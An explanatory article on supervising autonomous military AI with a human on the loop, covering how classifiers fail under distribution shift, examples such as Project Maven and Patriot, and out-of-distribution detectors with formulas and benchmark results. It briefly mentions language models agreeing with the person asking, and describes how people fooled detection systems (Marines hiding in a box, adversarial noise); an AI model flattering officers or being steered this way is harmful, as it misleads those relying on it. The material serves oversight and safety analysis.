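# Human-on-the-loop supervision of military AI in situations beyond its training data

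## What is human-on-the-loop supervision, and when is a situation beyond a system's training data?

In human-on-the-loop supervision, an automated system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in to stop it. Armed forces use it chiefly when events move too fast for a person to approve each shot, as in defence against ballistic missiles. It depends on the person recognising a mistake in time to prevent harm. This is hardest when a system that learned its behaviour from examples meets a situation those examples did not cover, because neither the developers nor the operator then has good evidence of what it will do.

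### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of detecting an object, identifying it, and deciding whether to fire. The phrase comes from control engineering; in *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds it in a 1965 NASA review. In 2012, Human Rights Watch applied it to weapons in three categories that later writers often cite. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before each use of force. With a human on the loop, also called supervised autonomy, the system selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can supervise it or intervene.

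The American Patriot air-defence system can switch between operator approval and operator veto, with the same radar, missiles and operator in both modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an army psychologist who worked with the system for about 35 years, describes how they differ. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it.

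An operator in the loop must approve a launch, so nothing happens while they are distracted, confused or still thinking. An operator on the loop can only veto it, so the missile launches in those same cases. Doubt, delay or a broken communications link then has the same effect as consent. The operator also needs a reason to stop the launch, rather than a reason to fire, and must find it before the missile launches.

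Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks five levels of human control, with approval third and a time-limited veto fourth. Sharkey, who chairs a group that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, rejects both. He thinks approval fails because people tend to accept what a computer proposes. He further objects to the veto because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians. This objection holds however alert the operator is, but it is weaker where inaction also kills, since a system that waits for an answer may let a real missile through. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an article from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, recommends "management by consent" (approval) over "management by exception" (veto), except where almost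 no time remains.

The U.S. Department of Defense classifies weapons differently. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This category includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous only when supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning.

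People use "the loop" to refer to different processes. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card from a project with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, so a human is in the loop. The missile then flies to a chosen volume of space, finds the aircraft with its own radar and steers into it, and no human is in that loop. For judging supervision, the useful loop is the decision to use force against one particular target. An officer who switched on an air-defence system in the morning is not in the loop for an afternoon engagement just because of that.

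DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the terms, partly because they set no standard for what the person contributes. Even someone asleep at the controls is still "on the loop". His example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time to do it that some critics regard the human as out of the loop. He is right that the terms don't establish the quality of supervision, but they are worth keeping to describe what a system does when nobody responds.

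### Watching and stopping

A supervisor must be able both to notice a failure and to halt it, though ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish the two. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them as oversight and control. Control prevents failures before or during operation, through means such as a programmed limit, a lock-out or a stop command. Oversight detects failures, repairs their effects or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. Much of it happens afterwards, through audits and accident reports, but the distinction is imperfect because the paper also recognises an "active" oversight, in which a person monitors a system in real time. A human on the loop performs active oversight by watching the system and exercises control by ordering it to halt, for example before a launch.

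Supervision requires both monitoring and the ability to intervene. Manheim and Homewood treat all oversight as dependent on the ability to detect failures; an operator who doesn't know that anything is wrong has no reason to press a stop button. The supervisor must also understand the system and its outputs, and be able to act before the harm occurs. Their civilian cases meet these conditions partly through preset limits that reduce what the human has to do. Autopilots have set altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, infusion pumps have dose ranges, and industrial robots work inside safety cages, all with people monitoring as well. Such limits help because someone could specify in advance what would count as abnormal. In a situation that nobody described in advance, the limits help less and supervision depends more on the person's judgement.

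The same difficulty affects decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person but do not use force themselves. The Department of Defense's directive excludes systems that are not weapons, while *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a wider definition of AI weapons that covers advising and decision-making. The directive's narrower scope is right for asking what happens by default, because a recommendation does no harm if nobody acts on it. It is much less useful for asking whether a person can catch an error. If everything the operator knows about a target came through the system, an input that causes the system to err will probably mislead the operator too, and the operator's approval adds little protection.

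### How the world departs from the training data

Engineers write the rules in older military software, while a machine-learning system gets its rules from examples, called training data. Developers collect radar tracks or camera images, label each with the right answer ("missile", "bird"), and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. The model ends up with whatever regularities happened to separate birds from missiles in that collection.

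Developers then test the model on examples they held back. A good score shows only that the model handles new cases of the same sort. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume that training, testing and operational data all come from one distribution, meaning one overall pattern of which cases occur and how often. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. A situation is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, when it differs from the training data in ways that make the learned behaviour unreliable.

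To tell the kinds of shift apart, let *x* be the input, such as an image, and *y* the correct answer. *p(x)* describes how often each input occurs, and *p(y|x)* describes which answer is correct for a given input.

**Changed conditions.** Here *p(x)* changes while *p(y|x)* stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, snow covers the ground, or a technician remounts a camera at a new angle. A truck under snow is still a truck, but the model trained on few images like it. Hodge and colleagues give the case of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The cause can also be inside the machine, as when a sensor mounting wears and vibrates, or one software module expects Celsius and another supplies Fahrenheit.

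A system may encounter **a new kind of object**, one for which its training data had no label. Hodge and colleagues treat this as a form of label shift, a change in *p(y)*. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses the same term for a milder change, in which the same kinds of object occur in new proportions. This can also cause errors. For example, a model trained on data from a test range where half the tracks were hostile may label too many tracks hostile at a base where almost none are. A truly new kind of object poses a more basic problem, because the correct label is not among those the model can assign.

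In concept shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, stays the same, but the probability of each label for a given input, *p(y|x)*, changes. Suppose fighters begin to travel in an ambulance. It looks the same as the vehicles the model has always classified as medical, but the correct description of what is inside has changed. A novelty detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data, would not flag the image because it looks ordinary. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an observer who saw the fighters get in.

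These kinds of shift overlap in practice. Hodge and colleagues list a changed camera angle among the causes of shifts in meaning, though by the formula above it looks like a change in conditions. For a supervisor, the useful difference is where a warning could come from. Anyone near the sensor can see snow, but a colleague in another office may be the one who knows about a new aircraft type, and perhaps only an intelligence report will mention the ambulance.

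### A matter of degree, and the operating envelope

Every new image differs at least slightly from the training images, so being new is not enough to put a situation beyond the training data. A model's reliability may fall gradually as conditions change from a dusting of snow to a blizzard, with no natural cutoff, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold.

Gaps can also have causes other than missing data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. The model may fail to learn a rare European sign because it appears in too few training images, or another sign because of the training settings the developers chose. A Chinese sign is a separate issue because the developers did not build the detector for China.

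The Chinese sign lies outside the operating envelope, the conditions for which the makers designed and tested the system. (Engineers of self-driving cars call this the "operational design domain".) People write the envelope down, so a commander can check it before deploying a system. Nobody can write down the coverage of the training data in the same way, because it depends on a large number of examples and on what the model learned from them. A situation can be inside the envelope but unfamiliar to the system, like the rare European sign. It can also be outside the envelope but partly familiar. A car designed for American roads is outside its envelope in Britain, although many of the pedestrians and much of the rain will look just as they did in training.

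Systems with handwritten rules can also face situations they were not designed for. Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, an anti-missile system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space, where few other objects could be mistaken for targets. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many tracks are ambiguous. Hawley calls the logic "brittle" there, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

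Staying inside the envelope therefore gives less assurance for learned systems than it seems to. Defence buyers rate a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale, where level seven means a prototype has been demonstrated in its operational environment. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a model can reach level seven and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution.

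### Why war produces unfamiliar situations

Combat data are scarce. Peacetime flying, for example, yields plenty of data on friendly aircraft on scheduled routes but very little on real attacks. Hodge and colleagues observe that some data are too dangerous or expensive to collect, and that some events happen too rarely to fill a dataset. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a paper on defence systems, adds that the same shortage limits testing, so testers may be unable to cover every foreseeable condition, let alone the uncommon ones.

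Equipment also changes during a war. Both sides field new drones, allies bring their own equipment, and crews replace damaged sensors with whatever is in stock. Any of these changes can unintentionally make the data a system receives differ from its training data.

An opponent can also choose a system's inputs deliberately to make it err. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* treats this as a separate category, called adversarial shift. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, along with unanticipated situations on the battlefield. An accidental change may not expose a weakness in the model, but an opponent who finds one will keep exploiting it, so ordinary testing can greatly underestimate failure rates in combat. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", meaning that people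 can be sure some will happen but cannot say which.

Wartime inputs can still fall within a system's training data. An air defense battery that faces the same model of attack drone every night, for example, may be operating well within it. But even a long run of such nights gives the operator no experience of supervising the system when something else arrives.

### The cargo drone

In a hypothetical example, developers have trained an air base's defence system on attack drones, missiles, friendly aircraft and birds. The system selects targets and launches interceptors by itself, but an operator at a console can stop it, so it has a human on the loop. A friendly cargo drone approaches with supplies. The training data contains no examples of this type of drone because it entered service after the developers gathered the data.

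Whether the drone is a new kind of object depends on how one reads the labels. The list includes "friendly aircraft", which would be correct, but the training examples with that label were other types of aircraft. Either way, the model has to classify the drone by its resemblance to things in the training data, and a small uncrewed aircraft flying low towards the base may look more like an attack drone than a transport plane. The specified envelope does not protect against this error if it covers all aircraft near the base, because the drone is then inside it and operators break no rule by leaving the system switched on.

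Retraining would deal with this drone, but another problem could still arise. Once the developers have added the type as friendly, an enemy could capture one, load it with explosives and send it back along the same route. Its track would look like that of a friendly drone, even though it was now a threat.

On the day of the first delivery, the base's logistics office has the flight on its schedule. The operator's screen shows a track labeled "attack drone", and the system will fire if the operator does nothing.

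## How do military AI systems fail in unfamiliar situations?

The operator's screen may show the label "attack drone" with a figure such as 98%. This looks like the probability that the object is an attack drone, and it can be close to that for objects like those in the training data. The figure is much less informative for the cargo drone, because the model calculates it only by comparing the labels it already has.

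### How a classifier reaches 98%

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns, such as edges in an image or changes of speed along a radar track. Later layers respond to combinations of patterns, called features, that helped separate the labels during training. The last layer turns the features into a score for each label.

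Because the cargo drone resembles the attack drones in the training data, "attack drone" gets a high score. Suppose the scores are 6 for "attack drone", 2 for "friendly aircraft" and 1 for "bird". (The score for "missile" is low enough to ignore.) A formula called the softmax converts these scores into shares that add up to 100%. If z_i is the score for label i, then its share is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

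where exp(z) means 2.718… raised to the power z, and the sum runs over all the labels. Here exp(6) is about 403.4, exp(2) about 7.4 and exp(1) about 2.7, which add up to 413.5. The share for "attack drone" is 403.4 / 413.5, or about 98%. "Friendly aircraft" gets just under 2% and "bird" less than 1%.

This calculation doesn't measure how familiar the drone is. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 5 from every score, which gives 1, −3 and −4, leaves the percentages unchanged. An object that matches every label badly can still score 98% on one label if it matches that label much better than the others. The percentages also have to add up to 100%, and the list has no label for "none of these".

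Engineers have often treated an object as unknown when the system gives even its most likely category a low probability. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that this assumes unknown objects will get low probabilities. The assumption fails for the cargo drone. Older software can also force an object into the wrong category. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile in 2003.

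### When confidence falls, and when it doesn't

Unfamiliar inputs often lower a network's softmax confidence. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains this by treating a trained network as a filter for the features that separated its training classes. An input without those features produces weak responses and so small scores. For example, if "attack drone" scores 0.6 and the two other classes score 0.2 and 0.1, the softmax gives "attack drone" only 44%. Across the image tests the paper reviewed, a familiar image got higher confidence than an unfamiliar one in roughly 75% to 99% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

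These tests mostly used images that looked little like the training images, such as clothing shown to a network trained on handwritten digits. Confidence falls less when an unfamiliar object resembles the ones in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports a network trained on digits whose average confidence was 99% on new digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on clothing and 49% on grey photographs. Letters share strokes with digits, much as a cargo drone shares its size and flight path with an attack drone. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes unjustifiably high confidence to overlap between unknown objects and the known classes they resemble.

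Hein and colleagues also proved that if one multiplies an input to a common type of network by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence in some label approaches 100%. The proof doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. In image experiments, Pearce and colleagues found that overlapping features caused more problems than such extrapolation. For air defence, resemblance is probably the bigger worry, since the friendly aircraft most at risk are the ones that look like threats.

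### Recognising the background instead of the vehicle

A network may also learn features that have nothing to do with the object. If tanks always stood on one patch of grass and trucks on another, the network could tell them apart by the grass alone. Radar images of vehicles are a well-studied example. Synthetic aperture radar, usually carried by an aircraft or satellite, can image the ground day or night, in any weather. Researchers have tested recognition software for decades on MSTAR, a public American set of these images covering ten types of military vehicle. Networks now score about 99% on it.

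Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, had traced this reliance on the background to the narrow range of conditions in which the images were collected, which gave each vehicle type its own background texture.

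The blanking test shows that the background reveals the vehicle type, but a network that can also see the vehicle might ignore the background. Shaya therefore ran a test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer Chinese dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings. A network trained on images from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, scored 96.8% on other images from those settings but 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland settings. Showing the network only a square around the vehicle, in both training and testing, raised its score in the new settings to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of its errors.

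Even so, 30.8% is a very poor score, and most of the drop remained after Shaya cut away most of the background. Some ground was still visible inside the square, but the vehicles' own radar signatures may also vary between settings. Better cropping alone would not solve the problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduced the images in *ATRNet-STAR*, tested 15 methods and found that those that had done well on older data could not cope with changes of scene and angle.

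Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, lost accuracy when conditions in the field changed. Much of its early training footage came from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise tanks, or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models, after which scores began to recover. According to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, the unit using Maven was frequently passing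 possible targets to Ukraine by May, about three months into the invasion.

The most quoted figures on Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to The Kyiv Independent's account of that report, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Military Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data, but says they measure accuracy on objects in general and that the low figure covers bad weather and poor visibility. The figures fit Manson's account of a steep fall. They are weaker evidence that people would have done better in the snow, because the 84% covers soldiers' work across various kinds of imagery. Maven's detections could also be useful when most of them were wrong. Kraus writes that more than half were incorrect in its early use in Somalia, but that during one raid an algorithm found a person in the bushes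 whom every human screener had missed.

### A new viewing angle

The clearest military report of overconfidence concerns an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported a description of the test given in 2021 by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

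These figures come from an official's spoken remarks, and the second could mean either an average confidence of 90% or high confidence in nine cases out of ten. Either way, the confidence figure would have given an operator almost no warning. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show how much of the failure was due to the angle.

Shaya measured the effect of viewing angle alone, though with radar images of civilian vehicles. Shaya trained each network on the same number of images, taken from one or more downward viewing angles, and tested it at other angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help, because accuracy depended on the distance to the nearest training angle.

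Armed forces are more likely to have a patchy collection, with images of most vehicles from most angles and a few gaps. Shaya imitated this by giving a network images of 30 vehicle types at a new angle while withholding those of the other ten. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised the ten types only 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any vehicle at that angle. With the patchy collection, it mistook 89.5% of the images of the ten types for one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned to treat the angle as a clue to the vehicle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes it as inevitable that a model in use will meet types of target it has no label for.

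It also recognised about 69% of the images of the 30 types at the new angle. Someone checking its work would mostly see vehicles it handled fairly well, and could easily conclude that it worked at that angle. Shaya calls the errors on the other ten types "confident", but the experiment counted labels and did not report confidence scores. The Air Force test is better evidence on confidence, though its numbers are rougher.

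### Degraded sensors and deception

A blocked or damaged sensor can make a familiar object look unfamiliar to the model. Manson says a drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on testing military vision models, lists bad weather, smoke, camouflage and partly hidden objects among the conditions that may degrade the models' performance. The model receives only the numbers from the sensor, so it cannot distinguish a dirty lens from a strange object unless engineers have added a separate check.

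If dirt hides the features that identify an object, the model may mislabel the object or fail to detect it. A missed object is worse for the supervisor because a wrong label at least appears on the screen, where the supervisor can question it.

US Marines produced this kind of silent failure on purpose in a test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Paul Scharre describes the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts it. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one carried a stripped fir tree. The system detected none of them. This was one small, informal trial, and Scharre said that it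 did not represent what AI could do by 2023. Still, the Marines evaded the system without knowing how its software worked, just by guessing that it had learned what walking people look like.

An opponent with more technical access can also raise the model's confidence. Hein and colleagues adjusted images of random noise until ordinary networks gave them an average confidence of about 100%, although the images contained no recognisable object. They used the networks' internal calculations, which an enemy may not have access to. But an enemy who finds a weakness can use it against every copy of the model.

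A retrained classifier would correctly identify a captured cargo drone packed with explosives as a cargo drone, and its high confidence in that classification would be justified.

### Models with broader training

General-purpose models learn from much more data than a classifier built for one base. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text, and a vision-language model learns from images as well. Such a model isn't limited to four labels, so it can identify an object as a "cargo drone" or report that it doesn't recognise it.

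Broader training leaves fewer things unfamiliar to a system. Pearce and colleagues found that networks first trained on a large general image collection, then adapted to a specific task, were less confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones in about 99% of comparisons. The average was about 88% for networks trained only on the task, though the two groups used different images.

The benefit depends on what the extra data contain. Shaya tested a model that had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. When the vehicle was missing from the MSTAR images, it scored 79.2%, against 73.3% for an ordinary network, which suggests that it had become better at using the background. In new settings it scored only 16.8%. The radar-trained model did better than the ordinary one in Liu and colleagues' tests, so it remains unclear which is better, but both did badly.

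General-purpose vision-language models have a similar weakness with infrared images, in which brightness represents heat. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) notes that the models used on such images were usually trained mostly on colour photographs and can give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might recognise a truck by its outline while misjudging whether the engine is warm. *ThermEval* (2026) found that models could tell that an image was thermal, but models of every size consistently failed to estimate temperatures. It attributes this partly to the models relying too much on expectations learned from language.

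This makes the limits of a general-purpose model harder to state. The developers of the base's classifier can list its four labels and check whether the training set included a cargo drone. Nobody can check a collection of billions of images and documents in the same way, and even if it included a cargo drone, the model may know the type from publicity photographs and still fail to recognise it in infrared. The model's wording is also a poor guide to its limits. A language model typically uses a softmax to choose each next word, and the resulting probabilities describe which words are likely to follow, not whether the statement is true.

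Language models have so far mattered more for military planning than for spotting targets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about the war in Iran, Manson says the models sped up the process around computer-vision targeting but did not find the targets themselves. She adds that such models tend to agree with the person asking. This is a particular problem in an unfamiliar situation, where the officer's question may contain a wrong guess.

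Errors in a plan can be harder to see than a wrong label. After the US Air Force tested AI planning software in 2025, an official told reporters that some of its plans were not viable, though he expected later versions to improve. Breaking Defense (2025) described the errors as subtle and therefore harder to catch. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The weapon, the target and the clouds could each have been familiar even though the combination was wrong. An operator can check the label "attack drone" against a flight schedule, but to catch this mistake a reviewer has to know that clouds can stop an infrared seeker from working and think to check the forecast.

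## Can a system detect that a situation is unfamiliar?

Engineers can pair the classifier with a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input's novelty score passes a threshold. At the air base, the console could show a warning next to "attack drone, 98%". Current detectors are good at flagging objects that look nothing like the training data, but they are much less reliable for something like the cargo drone, which resembles a known threat.

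### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector uses the softmax percentages that the classifier already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2017 as a baseline for later work. It takes the highest percentage,

S = max_i p_i

where p_i is the share for label i, and treats the input as unfamiliar if S is low. This takes almost no extra computing. It catches objects that match two labels about equally, and many objects with few of the features the network learned to use. It misses the cargo drone, because S is 98%.

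The energy score uses the raw scores z_i from before the softmax:

E = log Σ_i exp(z_i)

A low E suggests that the input is unfamiliar. (Some papers put a minus sign in front, which reverses this.) For the cargo drone, with raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, E is about 6.0. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the softmax at 98% but cuts E to about 1.0, so the energy score can indicate a weak match when the softmax percentage does not. Whether it does so for the cargo drone depends on the attack drones in the training data. If their E is usually near 10, 6.0 is suspiciously low, but if it is usually near 6, the cargo drone would not stand out as unfamiliar.

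The energy score can also fail to flag an ambiguous object. Suppose an object scores 6 for "attack drone", 6 for "friendly aircraft" and 1 for "bird". Its E is about 6.7, higher than the cargo drone's, even though its highest softmax percentage is lower, at just under 50%. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of evidence level (how strongly an input matches its best label) and sharpness (how far that label stands out from the others). They show that neither can in general be worked out from the other, so a detector that uses only one will miss some cases the other would catch.

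### Distance and disagreement

A different approach looks inside the network, at the features it computes just before the final scores. Each input becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and inputs with the same label tend to form a cluster. The detector measures how far a new point lies from the nearest cluster. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely each feature normally varies:

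D = min_k √[(f − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ_k)]

Here f is the new input's list of features and μ_k is the average list for label k. C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose two features vary independently. Attack drones average 4 on the first, with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The cargo drone measures 5 and 12, which is one standard deviation from the average on the first feature and four on the second, so its distance from the attack-drone average is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. If the features follow a bell curve, fewer than one attack drone in a thousand is that far from the average. A detector could therefore flag the cargo drone as unfamiliar even though "attack drone" is still the nearest label.

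A detector built on a classifier can recognise an unfamiliar input only if the network computes a feature that distinguishes it from familiar ones, and the network may have learned only the features that separate its own labels. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs has had no reason to learn what separates both from an aeroplane, and may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. *Position*, a paper that criticises such detectors, argues that this problem has no simple fix.

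Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. A common measure of disagreement is

I = H(average p) − average H(p), with H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The entropy H is high when the probability is spread over several labels. Suppose three of five networks give "attack drone" 98% and "friendly aircraft" 2%, while the other two give the reverse. Each network is confident, so the average H is about 0.10. Averaging the five networks' percentages gives about 60% and 40%, for which H is about 0.67, so I is about 0.58. If all five networks agreed exactly, I would be zero.

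Disagreement between networks catches cases where the training data did not settle the answer. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) reports how widely 50 networks differed on radar images. Every network scored at least 88% on images like those in training. On images taken from a steeper angle, the worst scored 11% and the best 96%, so those two must have labeled most of the images differently. The paper did not use disagreement as a detector, but its figures suggest that doing so would have raised an alarm. This method fails when all the networks have learned the same misleading pattern, such as identifying each vehicle type by the patch of ground under it. Running several networks also multiplies the computing needed.

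### Detectors built on vision-language models

Many recent detectors use CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, and produces similar lists for an image and a phrase that describes it. A detector can compare a picture with phrases such as "a photo of an attack drone" or "a photo of a bird" without training on the base's own data. The basic version, MCM, applies the softmax to these similarities and uses the highest share as its score.

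NegLabel, a more elaborate detector, adds about 10,000 other words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. If s_j is the image's similarity to phrase j and T is a constant, its score is in essence

S = Σ_known exp(s_j/T) / [Σ_known exp(s_j/T) + Σ_other exp(s_j/T)]

An image that matches the extra words better than the known labels gets a low score. This partly makes up for an ordinary classifier's lack of a "none of these" label. But to avoid flagging familiar objects, the method picks words far in meaning from the known labels. So it is probably better at detecting a kite than a cargo drone, whose name is close to two of the labels.

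The extra vocabulary helps only if it covers the unfamiliar things that may appear. De la Jara and colleagues found that NegLabel chose nearly the same words whatever the familiar images were, with an overlap of about 90%. The share of unfamiliar images it accepted as familiar was 13 percentage points lower than MCM's when the familiar images were everyday photographs, but 38 points higher when they were handwritten digits.

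### Setting the threshold and reporting the results

A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but wrongly flags more familiar ones. Developers usually set it with familiar data they have held back. They might score 1,000 familiar tracks and place the threshold so that the 50 most unusual trigger an alarm, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. They cannot set the rate of missed unfamiliar objects this way, because they have no sample of the unfamiliar objects the system will encounter. They can only test with stand-ins and hope that the real objects are no harder to detect.

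Researchers mostly report two figures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that guesses scores 50%, and a perfect one 100%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. In other words, it is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. (The letters stand for "false positive rate", because these papers count "familiar" as the positive result.)

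A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists an average AUROC of 94.8% for the detection method NegLabel on a standard test, in which the familiar images come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At a 5% false alarm rate, NegLabel missed 23.8% of the unfamiliar images. It missed 1.1% of photographs of plants and animals from outside those categories, but 40.5% of close-ups of textures.

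Test results depend heavily on the choice of images. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) sorts tests into far tests, which use images unlike the familiar ones; near tests, which use images similar to them in appearance or meaning; and hard tests, which contrast closely related groups of categories. For the base, a weather balloon would be a far case and the cargo drone a near one. Some test sets also contain mistakes. De la Jara and colleagues found that a photograph in one set of supposedly unfamiliar images also appears in ImageNet.

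### Current results

De la Jara and colleagues, two of whom work for the naval contractor Naval Group, tested seven detectors on 17 sets of familiar images. These are some of their results with CLIP, given as the percentage of unfamiliar images missed at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | Everyday photographs, 1,000 categories | Small photographs, 100 categories | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
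| MCM (highest softmax share) | 60.0 | 82.4 | 30.8 |
| Energy | 97.0 | 77.9 | 34.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.6 | 37.7 | 0.2 |
| NegLabel | 46.2 | 88.7 | 69.0 |

NegLabel did best of the four on everyday photographs and worst on the other two sets. Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on digits but almost useless on everyday photographs. Energy does worse here than it might with an ordinary classifier because CLIP's similarities are close together, so the formula measures little more than their average. Every detector missed more than 80% on at least one of the 17 sets. NegLabel's 46.2% is about double its score in *Debiased Negative Mining*, which used easier test images and a larger version of CLIP.

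Combining several kinds of evidence helps. De la Jara and colleagues built a detector that raises an alarm if the original score, the level or the sharpness is unusual. On five standard tasks, this cut MCM's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%. The combined detectors had miss rates between 22% and 32%, depending on the original score used, so the choice of score mattered much less than before. In a few cases the combination did worse because one noisy measure overrode a good one.

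CLIP is old by the standards of the field, and newer models may do better. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that both methods it tested improved as the underlying models grew. But a more capable model does not always make a big difference. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a detector that exchanges messages with a multimodal language model, which works with both images and text. On ImageNet photographs, the share of unfamiliar images it missed was less than one percentage point lower than with an earlier method. De la Jara and colleagues also tried two newer vision-language models, and changing the model often changed which detector did best.

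Specialised images remain difficult for these detectors. De la Jara and colleagues found that MCM did little better than chance on satellite images, because even the familiar images matched none of the labels clearly. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduced 3.1 million images for testing detectors, found that CLIP-based methods generally did worse than specialised detectors on one of its tasks, and concluded that such models cannot be a universal solution. Infrared images of aircraft would probably be difficult too.

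### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that catches nearly every unfamiliar object can produce mostly false alarms, because such objects are usually rare. Suppose the base's system follows 1,000 tracks, 10 of them unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, or 9.5 on average. If its false alarm rate is 20%, it also flags 198 of the 990 familiar tracks, and only about 1 in 22 alarms is real. If the rate is 1%, it flags about 10 familiar tracks, and roughly half of the alarms are real.

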